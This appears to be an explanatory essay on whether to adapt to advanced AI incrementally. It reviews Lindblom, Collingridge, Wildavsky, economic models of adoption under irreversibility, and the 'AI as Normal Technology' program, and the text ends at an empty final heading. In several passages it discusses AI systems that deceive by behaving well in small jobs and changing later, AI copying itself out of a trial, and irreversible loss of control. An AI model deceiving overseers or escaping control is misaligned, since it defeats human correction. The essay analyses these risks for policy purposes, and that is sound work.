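# Arguments for adapting to advanced AI step by step, and the assumptions they rest on

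## What does it mean to adapt to AI instead of planning for it?

Incremental adaptation to artificial intelligence (AI) means responding to the technology through small, correctable steps as its effects appear. It is also called "muddling through", a phrase the American political scientist Charles Lindblom made famous in 1959. Its opposite is a comprehensive plan, which fixes goals and controls for the whole AI transition in advance. A treaty that capped every developer's computing power and set the conditions now for each later increase would be such a plan. People who argue openly against such plans include computer scientists who expect AI to spread much as electricity did, economists who doubt that anyone can foresee the transition well enough to plan it, opponents of heavy regulation, and some writers who fear both an AI catastrophe and central control.

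Adapting step by step is different from doing nothing, though the two can look alike for a while. Suppose schools start using AI to mark essays. A ministry with a comprehensive plan would decide in advance what role AI will play in teaching for the next twenty years. A ministry that adapts might let fifty schools try the software, have teachers re-mark a sample, and change the rules before more schools join. A ministry that does nothing would let schools buy what they like and never find out whether the marks are any good. The University of Utah's *"Muddling Through"?*, a set of teaching notes on Lindblom, recommends building measures of success and points for review into a program and keeping future options open, which takes work and money.

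The difference between active adaptation and inaction matters when people cite history in favor of muddling through. In *Averting Catastrophe*, Morone and Woodhouse (1988) asked why nuclear power, toxic chemicals and other risky civilian technologies had produced no catastrophe in the United States despite close calls, and whether the country had been lucky or deliberate protection had helped. If protection was a large part of the reason, the record supports active adaptation but not a government that intends to do nothing.

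### Learning from small steps

*The Science of 'Muddling Through'* (Lindblom, 1959) begins with an official in charge of inflation policy. Under what Lindblom called the root method, the official lists every relevant value in order of importance (such as full employment, reasonable profits and the safety of small savings) and works out how much of one is worth how much of another. The official then lists every possible policy, from abolishing markets to abolishing all public controls, uses economic theory to compare them, and picks the one that achieves the most value.

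Under the branch method, or method of successive limited comparisons, the same official aims mainly to keep prices level and admits to ignoring many other goals. The official considers a few familiar policies and estimates what each would do from experience with similar small steps. The choice might be between steadier prices with some risk of unemployment and less steady prices with less of that risk. In choosing a policy, the official also decides how much of one goal to give up for another. The official repeats the process as conditions change.

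One attraction of this method is that people can agree on a policy without agreeing on its purpose. Someone who thinks AI may destroy humanity and someone who thinks it mostly makes customer service worse could both want companies to report serious accidents, even though they would never agree on goals, which is the first stage of the root method.

In the section *Succession of Comparisons*, Lindblom gave four reasons why officials who take small steps avoid serious and lasting mistakes. Past steps show them roughly what similar steps will do. They don't expect a small step to solve the problem, so they don't need predictions beyond what anyone knows. They can test their earlier predictions as they take each new step. And they can often correct an error fairly quickly, more quickly than if the steps were further apart. For example, nobody had a theory good enough to predict how schools, housing,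 jobs and policing together affect juvenile delinquency, but an official choosing between two juvenile court procedures could get by with the results of similar changes in the past.

Two of these reasons are harder to apply to AI. Past steps can inform the next one only if it resembles them, and an error can be corrected quickly only if someone is able to correct it. Lindblom could assume that both conditions held in most of the domestic policy he was writing about.

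The philosopher Karl Popper had made a related case in the 1940s against the wholesale redesigns of society that he found in Plato and Marx. He wanted "piecemeal social engineering", in which a government alters one institution, looks hard for what went wrong, and alters it again. Ezeugwu (2020) describes this attitude as Popper's view of science, conjecture followed by attempted refutation, applied to social policy. In *Science and the Idea of Social Engineering (I)*, Gedutis (2003) writes that for Popper, science and the open society share a readiness to admit mistakes. Popper objected to wholesale redesign partly because when a government changes everything at once, nobody can tell which measure had which result. Incrementalists would face the same problem if AI changed offices, schools and courts within the same few years, even though no planner had redesigned anything.

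Lindblom also answered the worry that small, partial decisions leave important things out. In *Relevance as Well as Realism*, another part of the 1959 article, he pointed out that no part of the American government took a comprehensive view of income distribution, yet a policy emerged from the mutual adjustment of farm groups, unions, school boards, tax authorities and others. Almost every interest, he wrote, had its "watchdog". He conceded that one agency might destroy something valuable before another could protect it, but replied that important values can get lost under any form of organization, including central planning. This reply works well for losses of ordinary size. But when a loss could be enormous and permanent, it matters a great deal which form of organization makes it less likely, and Lindblom's general remark does not help decide that.

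### Acting before or after the harm is visible

Lindblom and Popper wrote about governments choosing policies. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, applied their ideas to the control of technology, as *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) describes. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), he argued that people can change a technology easily while it is young, but do not yet know enough about its harms to justify changing it. By the time the harms are plain, control is slow and expensive. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts his example of the car. In 1908 anyone could have altered its design or the rules for its use, but no one could have foreseen the air pollution or the trouble with lead in gasoline.

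The later stage is so difficult because the technology has become entrenched. Other technologies come to depend on it, so changing it means changing them too. People also adjust their behavior around it. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains that groups with an interest in the technology's survival gather and resist control.

Collingridge saw no hope in better forecasting. He advised making decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that people can discover a mistake quickly and at little expense, that the mistake does little harm, and that they can undo the harm quickly. Genus and Stirling list the warning signs he looked for in a technology: long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialized infrastructure. He found them in nuclear power, system-built tower blocks, large irrigation schemes and the space shuttle.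 A big AI data center would show most of them, though the software running in it might show few. Collingridge also held that societies should avoid decisions they cannot take incrementally. This doctrine is much stricter than "try it and see", and someone who applied it consistently might oppose an AI project because nobody could reverse it.

Croy raised an objection that seems right. Making a technology correctable costs money, and a developer has to decide how much to spend on it. If no one in 1908 could foresee smog, no one could have priced a system for monitoring it either. Complete ignorance gives us no reason to prefer a flexible path to any other, so the argument for flexibility needs some of the foresight that Collingridge said was unavailable. Collingridge's defense was that one can judge a system's flexibility by looking at the system itself, without forecasting how it will interact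 with the world. That lets us rank options by flexibility, but it doesn't tell us how much flexibility is worth paying for, a question economists address in formal work on the value of waiting. Croy concluded only that prediction comes in degrees and that a society should keep some correctable options among those it develops. Anyone who argues that we should adapt to AI step by step because nobody can know anything about its future has to deal with this objection.

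The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky was more hostile to foresight as a basis for policy. The essay *Carrying the Fire*, from the site Hidden Cove, quotes his contrast between anticipation, "a mode of control by a central mind" that tries to prevent dangers before they do damage, and resilience, the capacity to cope with unexpected dangers once they show themselves. Forbidding a drug until its maker proves it safe is anticipation. A drug industry that can quickly develop treatments for new diseases is a form of resilience. Wildavsky's argument was that among a multitude of imagined dangers we cannot tell which will turn out to be real, and that money and rules spent on the wrong ones leave a society weaker when the real one arrives. He thought wealth did much of the protecting, and compared the Los Angeles earthquake of 1971 with the slightly smaller one that killed far more people in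 Managua the next year. (The comparison is less clean than he made it sound. Los Angeles had building codes, and a building code is anticipation.)

Resilience in this sense is active, because a society has to build the capacity to limit damage and recover from a shock before it comes. Several current proposals for AI, including the "AI as normal technology" program, make resilience central to policy.

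Even so, Wildavsky agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, though he held that resilience is usually better, according to the publisher's summary of *Searching for Safety* (1988). Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) wrote in *The Prophylactic Presidency* that reacting is not enough when the slightest error could spread through a whole system and cause a catastrophe, and that we would then need to anticipate "difficulties from which we could not recover". Many people who want strict controls on AI believe that AI is such a case. They could accept most of Wildavsky's general theory and still disagree with an incrementalist about how it applies to AI.

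### Defending adaptation and merely doing it

Lindblom defended incremental policymaking, but he also observed that democracies change their policies almost entirely this way. A legislature that passes a law on fake videos one year and a law on chatbots the next is therefore behaving as legislatures usually do, and it may have no opinion about whether this approach suits AI. Deadlock, lobbying or a crowded calendar would produce the same series of laws.

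Unlike the legislature, Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst and critic of precautionary regulation, argues for adaptation. In *Evasive Entrepreneurs and the Future of Governance* (2020), he says that societies typically find ways to "adapt, and muddle through" major change because people are resilient and learn from constant trial and error. We can examine what that learning depends on and whether those conditions will hold. The legislature gives no argument to examine, and the fact that its conduct looks incremental is no evidence that anyone has considered when an incremental approach works. So the arguments to examine are those of people who openly defend adaptation.

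### Three premises and a test

An open case for adapting to AI step by step tends to rest on assumptions about reversibility, warning time and the speed of diffusion.

The reversibility premise is that people can undo harmful steps, or contain the damage, after they notice them. A bank that finds its AI loan screener rejecting creditworthy applicants can switch it off, reopen the files and pay compensation. But a developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded, even if it takes down the page.

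The warning-time premise is that signs of serious danger appear early enough for a response to work. Suppose a developer's tests show that a new model can guide a novice through an attack on a hospital's computers, and models with that ability reach the general public a year later. Hospitals then have a year to repair their systems. If the tests miss the ability, hospitals may first learn of it from an attack.

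The diffusion-speed premise is the assumption that AI spreads slowly enough for the economy and institutions to adjust. Diffusion is the social process in which people take up a technology and organizations change to fit it, so a model's release date is weak evidence of how fast diffusion happens. A law firm can take an afternoon to buy software that drafts contracts, then years to change how it trains junior lawyers, checks for errors and bills clients. Professional bodies can write rules during those years, but this would be much harder if most firms reorganized within months.

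All three are claims about relative speed or relative size. Three months' warning is plenty of time to patch software but nearly useless for negotiating a treaty. A rich government may be able to reverse a harm that would be permanent for a small town. The claim that AI will spread "gradually" is therefore too vague to be right or wrong unless it specifies what the spread is slow compared to.

For each author, we ask whether the premise is stated, implied or absent, and what observation would count against it. The premise is stated if the author names it as a condition of the argument. It is implied if the author's advice would fail without it. For example, someone who recommends regulating only after harm appears assumes, without saying so, that this will be soon enough. The premise is absent if the author neither addresses it nor relies on it.

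The older writers do fairly well on the opening question. Lindblom was cautious about reversibility, saying only that officials can *often* repair errors fairly quickly, and he conceded that warning can fail in his remark about watchdogs who arrive too late. Collingridge explicitly required that errors be quick to discover and cheap to correct. Wildavsky made an exception for harms beyond recovery. The speed of diffusion hardly comes up in Lindblom because his official takes the steps and so controls their pace. With AI, companies and their customers take most of the steps, and the official has to keep up.

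Observations that test these premises are useful only if they can be made before it is too late to act on them. A failed attempt to withdraw a moderately harmful model, for example, would be evidence against the reversibility premise without anyone having to wait for an irreversible disaster. The warning-time premise would be weakened if testers found a dangerous ability only after millions of people had the model, and the diffusion-speed premise if a profession handed most of its work to AI before its regulator had finished revising a single rule. One such case would not always be decisive. The claim that most AI mistakes are correctable is compatible with a few that are not, provided none of them is very large. It is a far stronger claim that no AI mistake will be beyond recovery, and a long run of small, well-corrected mistakes does little to establish it.

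## When does adjusting along the way beat acting in advance?

Since the 1970s, economists have had a way to work out how much it is worth paying to keep a decision correctable. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, looked at decisions such as whether to develop a piece of wild land. Suppose a government can dam a valley now or leave it alone for ten years. If it builds, the valley is gone. If it waits, it may learn that the valley holds something precious, or nothing much, and it can still build. Building now throws away the chance to use that information. What the chance is worth is the option value of waiting. (Economists often write "quasi-option value", to keep it apart from an older idea about people who dislike risk.)

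The French economist Claude Henry reached the same conclusion in the same year and named it the irreversibility effect. When one choice is permanent and better information is expected, a decision-maker should lean toward the choice that can still be changed, even if it offers somewhat lower expected gains today. This holds even for someone who is indifferent to risk. It requires all three of the conditions the OECD lists, which are uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn.

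The irreversibility effect favors whichever action is easier to undo, though people often read it as an argument for caution about new technology. The OECD points out that the costs of a policy can be irreversible too. If a government orders an industry to install expensive single-purpose equipment and the danger turns out to be imaginary, no one can get the money back.

Arrow and Fisher's argument also assumes that information arrives with time, whether or not anyone builds, as Hanemann (1985) pointed out in *Quasi-Option Value*. That is reasonable for a valley, since biologists can survey it before anyone builds there, but people dispute whether it holds for AI.

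### Small steps in a two-period example

Suppose a technology produces a gain of 10 in each of two periods if it is safe and a loss of 60 in each if it is harmful. It has a 10% chance of being harmful, and a gain next period counts as much as a gain now. One period of full use is then worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 60 = 3 on average.

Suppose first that everyone learns the truth after period one and the government can stop a harmful technology. Deploying at once yields 3 in the first period. In the second, use continues only if the technology is safe, which adds 0.9 × 10 = 9, for a total of 12. Waiting yields nothing in the first period and the same 9 in the second. Deploying at once is better here because the truth emerges either way and a harmful technology would be used for only one period.

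If the harm instead persists once the technology is in use, the second period of deployment is again worth 3 whatever the news, and the total value of deploying now falls to 6. Waiting is still worth 9. An official who forgot that information was coming would have valued waiting at only 3 (skipping a period, then deploying without knowing more) and would have deployed immediately. The difference between 9 and 3 is the option value.

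If only use reveals whether the technology is safe, though, waiting is worth 3, because the government knows no more in period two than in period one. Deploying everywhere is worth 6 even when harm persists, and a pilot covering a quarter of the economy is better still. The pilot earns a quarter of 3, or 0.75, in the first period. If the technology is safe, the government extends it to everyone, which adds 9. If it is harmful, the harm persists in that quarter of the economy, for an expected loss of 0.1 × 0.25 × 60 = 1.5. The total is 0.75 + 9 − 1.5 = 8.25.

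| How the truth emerges, and whether harm can be stopped | Deploy everywhere | Wait one period | Pilot in a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| With time; can be stopped | 12 | 9 | 9.75 |
| With time; persists | 6 | 9 | 8.25 |
| Only through use; can be stopped | 12 | 3 | 9.75 |
| Only through use; persists | 6 | 3 | 8.25 |

The pilot is the best choice in only one of the four rows, where harm is permanent and can be discovered only through use. This is a narrower case for incrementalism than its defenders usually make. But the pilot is never the worst choice. A government that doesn't know which row it is in will fall short of the best choice by at most 2.25 if it runs the pilot, compared with 3 if it deploys everywhere and 9 if it waits. This is a decent argument for small steps under ignorance, and one can accept it without believing that AI is harmless.

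All the pilot figures assume that the pilot will certainly reveal the truth. If a pilot of any size could do that, the government should make it tiny, because with persistent harm, a pilot covering 1% of the economy would be worth 8.97.

### Two models of how fast to adopt AI

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) assume that people learn over time whether a new technology has seriously harmful uses. In their model, many sectors of an economy use an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. In their numerical example, there is a 20% chance that the new technology has such uses. If it does, people find out after 20 years on average, and half of the sectors using it by then cannot switch back. The damage grows with the technology's quality, because a more capable AI can do more harm if misused.

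Each year without a disaster slightly lowers the estimated risk. Under their updating rule, 20 such years bring the 20% down to about 8%. A planner who cares about the whole of society should switch a sector over once the extra output it gains this year exceeds the expected loss from switching. That loss is the chance of a disaster this year, times the chance that the sector gets stuck, times the value of everything it would then lose. The least dangerous sectors therefore switch first. The rest follow slowly, then faster as confidence grows.

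In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, if the old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, full adoption should take about 40 years. If the new one improves by 3.8%, it should take almost 60. Adoption should be slower in the second case because faster growth makes getting stuck much more harmful, while a short delay gives up only a small part of the future benefits. With the future discounted at 4% a year, a permanent loss that grows by 2.6% a year is worth about 71 times its first year's value, and one that grows by 3.8% is worth 500 times.

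The 40 and 60 years in the example are not a timetable for AI. The new technology starts out no better than the old one and pulls ahead by at most 1.8 percentage points a year, so there is little to gain from hurrying. Under the formula, the first sectors switch after roughly 18 years in the slow case and 9 in the fast one, so sectors start adopting the faster-growing technology sooner but finish later. The model also breaks down if growth exceeds the discount rate. The paradox depends on large damage, because faster growth speeds up adoption when the harm is smaller than the technology's output.

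Acemoglu and Lensman's results on regulation depend less on those numbers. Companies bear only part of the damage, so they adopt the technology too early. They may also adopt it in the wrong order across sectors, since AI-made disinformation could be terrible for democracy but profitable for a social media platform. A government can change the order by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk looks low, whereas a uniform tax only slows everyone down. The model thus supports gradual adoption, but unlike muddling through as most people understand it, the government imposes restrictions before any harm appears.

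In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) changed Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption about learning and reached nearly the opposite advice. He called their kind of learning "lab learning" and contrasted it with learning by doing, in which only real use reveals harm. In his two-period model, if an AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this equals the share of the economy using it.

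If adoption is reversible, the planner should deploy everywhere or nowhere, and may want to deploy even at an expected loss in the first period. If the chance of harm in the two-period example rises to 20%, the first period is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 60 = −4. The second is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, because by then the government has learned whether the technology is harmful and can stop if it is. The total is 4, so deploying is worthwhile despite the expected loss in the first period. Above a 25% chance of harm, the total is negative and the government should not deploy.

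If adoption is irreversible, an optimistic planner should slow down, and a moderately pessimistic one may still want to start in order to learn. But under Gans's detection rule, a pilot covering a quarter of the economy misses the harm three times out of four, and the harmful technology then spreads to the whole economy. This lowers the pilot's value from 8.25 to 4.875, which is worse than the 6 from deploying everywhere at once. The pilot beats 6 only if it catches the harm more than half the time. The best first step under Gans's rule is a large one, covering three quarters of the economy and worth 6.375.

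So the case for small steps requires them to show what would happen at a larger scale. Often they do. A drug trial on a few thousand people can reveal a common side effect that would affect millions. But some harms come from people adjusting to one another, and those may not show up until a technology is everywhere. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary from Economic Policy, the journal that published Gans's paper, describes misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess without real deployment. A trial in fifty schools would probably show whether AI marks essays accurately, but it would reveal little about how studying changes when every student and every employer has the same software.

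Gans seems to trust small experiments more than his model warrants. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), an article for a general audience, he recommended running more of them while it is still possible to limit the damage, instead of pausing. That advice is sensible if a small experiment is likely to find the problem, but he assumes in his formal model that it usually won't.

Agencies can also combine a restriction with an experiment. *Regulation of Emerging Risks* (2016), a law article that covers fracking, e-cigarettes and autonomous vehicles, proposes that agencies impose a moratorium on a risky technology and organize experiments while it lasts. The moratorium protects the public and keeps the industry from becoming powerful enough to block the rules, a danger that neither Gans nor Acemoglu and Lensman include in their models.

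Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allowed for learning both by waiting and by doing. They assumed that a company cannot undo its deployments, and that the regulator knows neither how the company learns nor exactly how far its interests differ from society's. Under these assumptions, the regulator gets the best worst-case result by capping how far the company can scale up in each period and resetting the cap as new information comes in. No other policy with that worst-case result is one the regulator would never want to abandon halfway. This is perhaps the best formal support for adaptation. Still, the regulator needs some estimate of the danger to set the cap, and Koh and Sanguanmoo left the questions of where the limits should be and who should decide to democratic debate.

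### What trial and error needs

The economists' assumptions about learning and reversal resemble conditions that political scientists had found by studying regulators. Morone and Woodhouse concluded that trial and error works well only if errors have "bearably mild" effects and understandable feedback arrives fairly soon.

Morone and Woodhouse had expected pesticides to fail on both counts, and were surprised. Beekeepers noticed dead bees soon after farmers began spraying in the 1870s, and a simple test with a netted tree confirmed the cause. By the 1890s agricultural advisers were telling farmers to wait until the blossom was over. But persuasive evidence against DDT took about 25 years to accumulate. Morone and Woodhouse judged that such delays had slowed learning without preventing it, and that Americans were safer from pesticides in the 1980s than a generation or two earlier. But the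 environment had tolerated pesticides better than anyone could reasonably have expected.

Quick feedback can also be useless if it doesn't show what caused the result. When a police department sends more patrols into the subway and crime falls, the cause may be the patrols or an improving economy. A department that wrongly credits the patrols won't understand why the same tactic fails elsewhere.

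When the conditions are missing, Morone and Woodhouse advised regulators to create them. If errors could be severe, regulators should put protections in place before they experiment. If the causes are unclear, they should run pilot programs that hold other factors constant. If feedback is slow, they should try several approaches at once. The Manhattan Project did this with competing ways of enriching uranium because it had no time to test them one by one. Woodhouse and Collingridge later developed this approach in the 1990s under the name "intelligent trial and error".

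The model case of incremental adaptation was the regulation of recombinant DNA, the splicing of genes from one organism into another. In the mid-1970s the US National Institutes of Health prohibited six classes of experiment and required containment for all the others. Scientists tested the worst scenarios they could think of, and as the results came back reassuring, the agency relaxed the rules and eventually dropped all the prohibitions. Nuclear regulators, by contrast, kept adding precautions once reactors grew too large for engineers to guarantee that a containment building would hold. Morone and Woodhouse attribute the difference to the dangers of gene splicing being much easier to contain and test than those of a reactor.

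### When one error can be fatal

In the two-period example, the pilot did well because a trial at a quarter of full scale risked only a quarter of the loss. Suppose instead that a harmful technology does its full, persistent damage at any scale, as an escaped pathogen or an AI system that copied itself out of the trial might. The pilot still reduces the first period's gain but no longer reduces the loss. It is now worth 0.9 × (2.5 + 10) − 0.1 × (60 + 60) = −0.75, which is worse than never using the technology.

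If a loss is large enough to end everything, there is no later period in which to apply what was learned. Calculations of the damage also become doubtful. Acemoglu and Lensman measured damage as lost output, up to five times what a sector produces, and acknowledged that a fixed exchange rate between output and harm may not hold for existential risk.

A good track record also becomes less reassuring. If each step carries a 1% chance of catastrophe, the chance of a catastrophe within fifty steps is about 40%, yet the record will look perfect until it happens. Ruling out a 1% risk with 95% confidence would take about 300 similar steps without a catastrophe. In both AI models, whether the technology is harmful never changes, so years without harm are evidence about later years. If each more capable AI system brings a new danger, the good behavior of the last system is much weaker evidence that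 the next one will be safe.

Going slowly helps only if safety research turns the extra time into protection. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Li Gan, 2026) separates two dangers. The danger of having a given AI system in use builds up month by month, while the danger of advancing to a stronger one depends only on how far developers advance. If developers take the same steps more slowly, they face the same danger from the steps and more months of exposure between them. In Gan's scenario, which uses the judgments of a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, the chance of irreversibly losing control of AI is 75% at full speed. It falls to 8% under a policy that puts spare computing power into safety research, provided that the research is productive enough, but nobody has measured how productive it is.

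Learning is still useful when it doesn't require taking the fatal step. In the example, waiting is worth 9 however bad the harm, as long as people can learn the truth some way other than through use. In 1985 engineers at Idaho Falls deliberately subjected a small reactor to a loss of coolant to see which radioactive products a serious accident would release. They learned this without melting down a full-sized plant. Morone and Woodhouse doubted that even several full-sized meltdowns would have settled the larger question, because a meltdown can take so many courses. An incrementalist who accepts that an AI error could be fatal needs a failure like the small reactor's, mild enough to survive and similar enough to the fatal one to learn from.

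## What does the "AI as normal technology" program propose?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that societies can handle AI much as they handled earlier powerful technologies. They use "normal" broadly enough to include electricity and the internet, and they expect AI to transform the economy over several decades. They reject the picture of AI as something like a new species, autonomous and perhaps superintelligent, which people could control only through drastic policies or a technical breakthrough.

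The essay combines a description of today's AI, a forecast, and advice on how to treat the technology. Narayanan and Kapoor forecast what they consider the median outcome and put no probabilities on it. Someone who thinks there is a one in ten chance that AI ends in catastrophe could therefore agree with them about the median and still want strict controls because of that risk.

### From a new method to a changed economy

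The program rests on the claim that a long chain of events lies between a more capable AI and its effects on society. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Developers build applications with it, people and firms adopt the applications, and eventually organizations, norms and laws change to fit. For example, researchers might invent a model that can summarize text, and developers might use it to build a product that summarizes patients' records. Doctors would then start using the product, and eventually their hospital would rearrange its shifts, training and legal responsibilities around it. Narayanan and Kapoor claim that something slows down every stage.

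Researchers slow the invention of methods by crowding around popular ideas. They neglected neural networks for decades, and it is harder for new ideas to catch on in fields that publish more papers. Computing costs also slow invention. But Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument holds even if AI methods improve arbitrarily fast, because the delay it relies on comes after methods are invented.

Applications take time to develop because a system that can do a task is often not reliable enough to be trusted with it. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Developers of self-driving cars used a similar loop, in which better software allowed more driving and more driving produced better data. This took over two decades because mistakes happened on real roads, so developers could not expand the driving quickly. Much of what an organization knows is also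 unwritten, so developers may have to repeat the learning in each industry or even each company.

Adoption is slow because people have to change their habits. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. In a September 2025 follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor added that almost a year after ChatGPT gained models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users were using them on any given day.

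Structural change is the slowest stage, as it was when factories took decades to reorganize around electric power. It often requires many parties to act together, and they may fail to do so. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone involved can see the drawbacks.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the longest delays where errors are dangerous. They had earlier listed about 50 ways institutions use machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime, and found mostly simple statistical techniques that were decades old. Health software company Epic's tool for predicting sepsis shows why institutions are careful. It did well in the company's own tests, then missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly detecting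 sepsis that a doctor had already noticed.

Better AI could shorten some of these delays more than others. A more capable system might need less data to learn a job or might infer a company's unwritten rules, but it could not by itself repeal a medical licensing law. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor say that many of the limits on AI's power "are (and should be)" external to the technology. The words in brackets imply that slow diffusion is partly a policy choice, so the forecast would be less accurate if a government stopped enforcing its safety rules. Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to speed up useful adoption with clear liability rules, training and open public data. They see no conflict between regulation and diffusion, and often there is none, but faster adoption would also leave institutions less time to adjust.

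### Control at the point of use

Narayanan and Kapoor propose keeping capable AI systems from becoming powerful in the first place. Many people who fear superintelligence assume that a sufficiently capable AI will become powerful, so they try to make sure its goals are good, which is the alignment approach. Under Narayanan and Kapoor's proposal, the organization that uses an AI would give it access only to what its task requires, monitor it, audit it periodically, and install circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a safety threshold. They don't want a human to approve every decision, because they think the human would end up approving decisions without scrutiny or the organization would lose to a less careful competitor. They expect a growing share of human work to consist of supervising AI and telling it precisely what to do.

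Fraudulent email shows why Narayanan and Kapoor don't want to rely on the model for protection. A criminal can ask one AI to collect public information about an employee and another to write a persuasive message. Each request looks innocent, and the model writing the email has no information about whether it is for marketing or theft. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training work against the message whether a person or an AI wrote it. For biological weapons, they would likewise put the defenses where people buy the materials they need.

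Narayanan and Kapoor also expect ordinary caution to catch AI systems with badly specified goals. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible broke traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone gave it an important job. This works if behavior in small jobs predicts behavior in large ones. A deceptive system would behave well in small jobs and change later, and they acknowledge that researchers have already observed some deception in leading models. They call deception "a mere engineering problem", arguing that developers can inspect a system's internals, use other AIs to detect deception, and fall back on the same downstream defenses. Those are real advantages, but they don't establish how often inspection will succeed, and the argument from ordinary caution depends on that.

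Competition might push companies to deploy AI carelessly. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that this has happened in many industries and that regulators know how to stop it, by making companies bear the consequences of poor safety. Among self-driving car companies, the cautious Waymo did well while Cruise lost its license and fell behind. They concede that social media went differently, where harm was hard to trace to a product and regulators were slow.

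"AI as Normal Technology" explicitly leaves military AI out of its analysis because it involves classified capabilities and unusual dynamics. This is a large omission, because armed forces have strong reasons to deploy AI before their rivals do, and lawsuits and lost customers do little to restrain them.

### Policy without risk probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor think that weighing policies by expected loss, as in the two-period example, cannot work for AI catastrophe. An insurer can price car accidents because there have been millions of them, and a poker player can calculate odds because the rules and the deck are known. There is no useful set of past cases for AI catastrophe and no precise model of it, so the published probabilities are personal judgments, which often differ by orders of magnitude. The effects of the policies are just as uncertain, and a restriction might increase the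 danger. They also cite a principle from liberal political thought, that the state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

"AI as Normal Technology" proposes that governments look for policies acceptable to people with different values, and prefer those that would still help, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind them turned out to be wrong. It also proposes that governments fund better evidence, for instance on how criminals actually use AI.

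This is a reasonable way to choose among policies that nearly everyone could accept. But a government that has adopted all of those still faces other choices, such as whether to allow companies to publish powerful models. Anyone who says yes is assuming that the risk of disaster is low enough to accept, even if they refuse to put a number on it.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI acts against its developers' or users' intentions with disastrous results, a "speculative" risk. They mean that the true risk may be zero and that research could establish whether it is. Similarly, when astronomers in early 2025 gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, it was already either on course to hit or not, and further measurements settled the question. By contrast, more observation would do much less to settle a 10% estimate of the risk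 of nuclear war in the next decade, because the outcome depends on events that haven't happened yet.

A speculative risk can be large under this definition. The asteroid risk would still have been speculative if its probability had been 60%. The comparison does support spending on research, if the research can settle the question before someone builds the dangerous system.

### Why they reject nonproliferation

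Nonproliferation means limiting how many actors can obtain powerful AI, through export controls on chips, licenses for developers, or bans on publishing model weights. Narayanan and Kapoor consider it unenforceable. Many organizations have published their code, data and training methods, and states and rich companies can easily afford to train a leading model. As costs fall, more actors can afford it, so the controls would have to become stricter and stricter to keep working.

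Narayanan and Kapoor also think nonproliferation creates single points of failure. If thousands of applications run on the same model, a flaw in that model affects them all, much as worms in the 2000s could spread through computers running Microsoft Windows. And if a society's main protection is that only a few companies have a dangerous model, one theft of the weights removes it, and hospitals or banks that relied on it may have no other defenses. Restriction also denies outside researchers the deep access they need to study safety. Narayanan and Kapoor even argue that keeping control with developers tends to produce AI systems with more autonomy and more access to private data, which increases the danger the controls were supposed to reduce.

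The point about Windows is a good argument for having several models, but eight licensed developers could avoid a monoculture without anyone publishing weights. A government can also restrict a dangerous model while strengthening its hospitals. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that in practice the restrictions will draw attention away from the hospitals. They may be right, but they don't test this claim about politics.

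### Four groups of resilience measures

As an alternative to nonproliferation, "AI as Normal Technology" proposes resilience, an idea it takes from the legal scholars Marchant and Stevens (2017). They compared ways of governing emerging technologies. Risk analysis and precaution try to deal with harm in advance, so regulators have to predict it, which is hard when a technology changes quickly and has many uses. Liability deals with harm afterwards. Resilience combines elements of acting before harm and acting after it.

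Marchant and Stevens divided legal tools for resilience into procedural and substantive ones. IRGC's *Advancing Resilience through Law* (2018) explains that procedural tools set up a process for finding and fixing problems early, for example by giving an agency the authority to review its own rules periodically. Substantive tools put protection in place beforehand. Examples in a summary from ASU College of Law include stockpiles, technology kill switches, backup regulations that take effect when needed, and proof that a company can pay for the harm it causes.

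Narayanan and Kapoor cite Marchant and Stevens for the view that methods for managing risk in advance suit AI poorly. But according to the ASU College of Law summary, resilience "cannot and should not" replace risk analysis and precaution entirely, and is meant to reduce our dependence on them. Someone could accept both points and still favor licensing the most dangerous models.

The program sorts its own measures into four groups:

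| Purpose | Examples | If AI became superintelligent |
|---|---|---|
| Protect society in general | A free press, equitable labor markets | Still useful |
| Build the capacity to respond | Research funding, technical experts in government, transparency rules | Still useful |
| Defend against AI dangers | Early warning systems, incident reports, whistleblower protection, help for defenders to adopt AI | Still useful |
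| Spread AI and control over it | Open models, more competition, several regulators instead of one | Could make it harder to control |

Narayanan and Kapoor themselves make the admission in the last row. They recommend that governments "cautiously pursue" these measures for now while improving their readiness to change course. But they had asked for policies that do no harm if their assumptions fail, and by their own account these measures could do a great deal of harm. It would help to treat the measures in that row separately. A government can merge its regulators again or stop promoting competition, but it can't recall published weights, so readiness to change course is much less useful for open models than for anything else in the table.

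### What the program assumes

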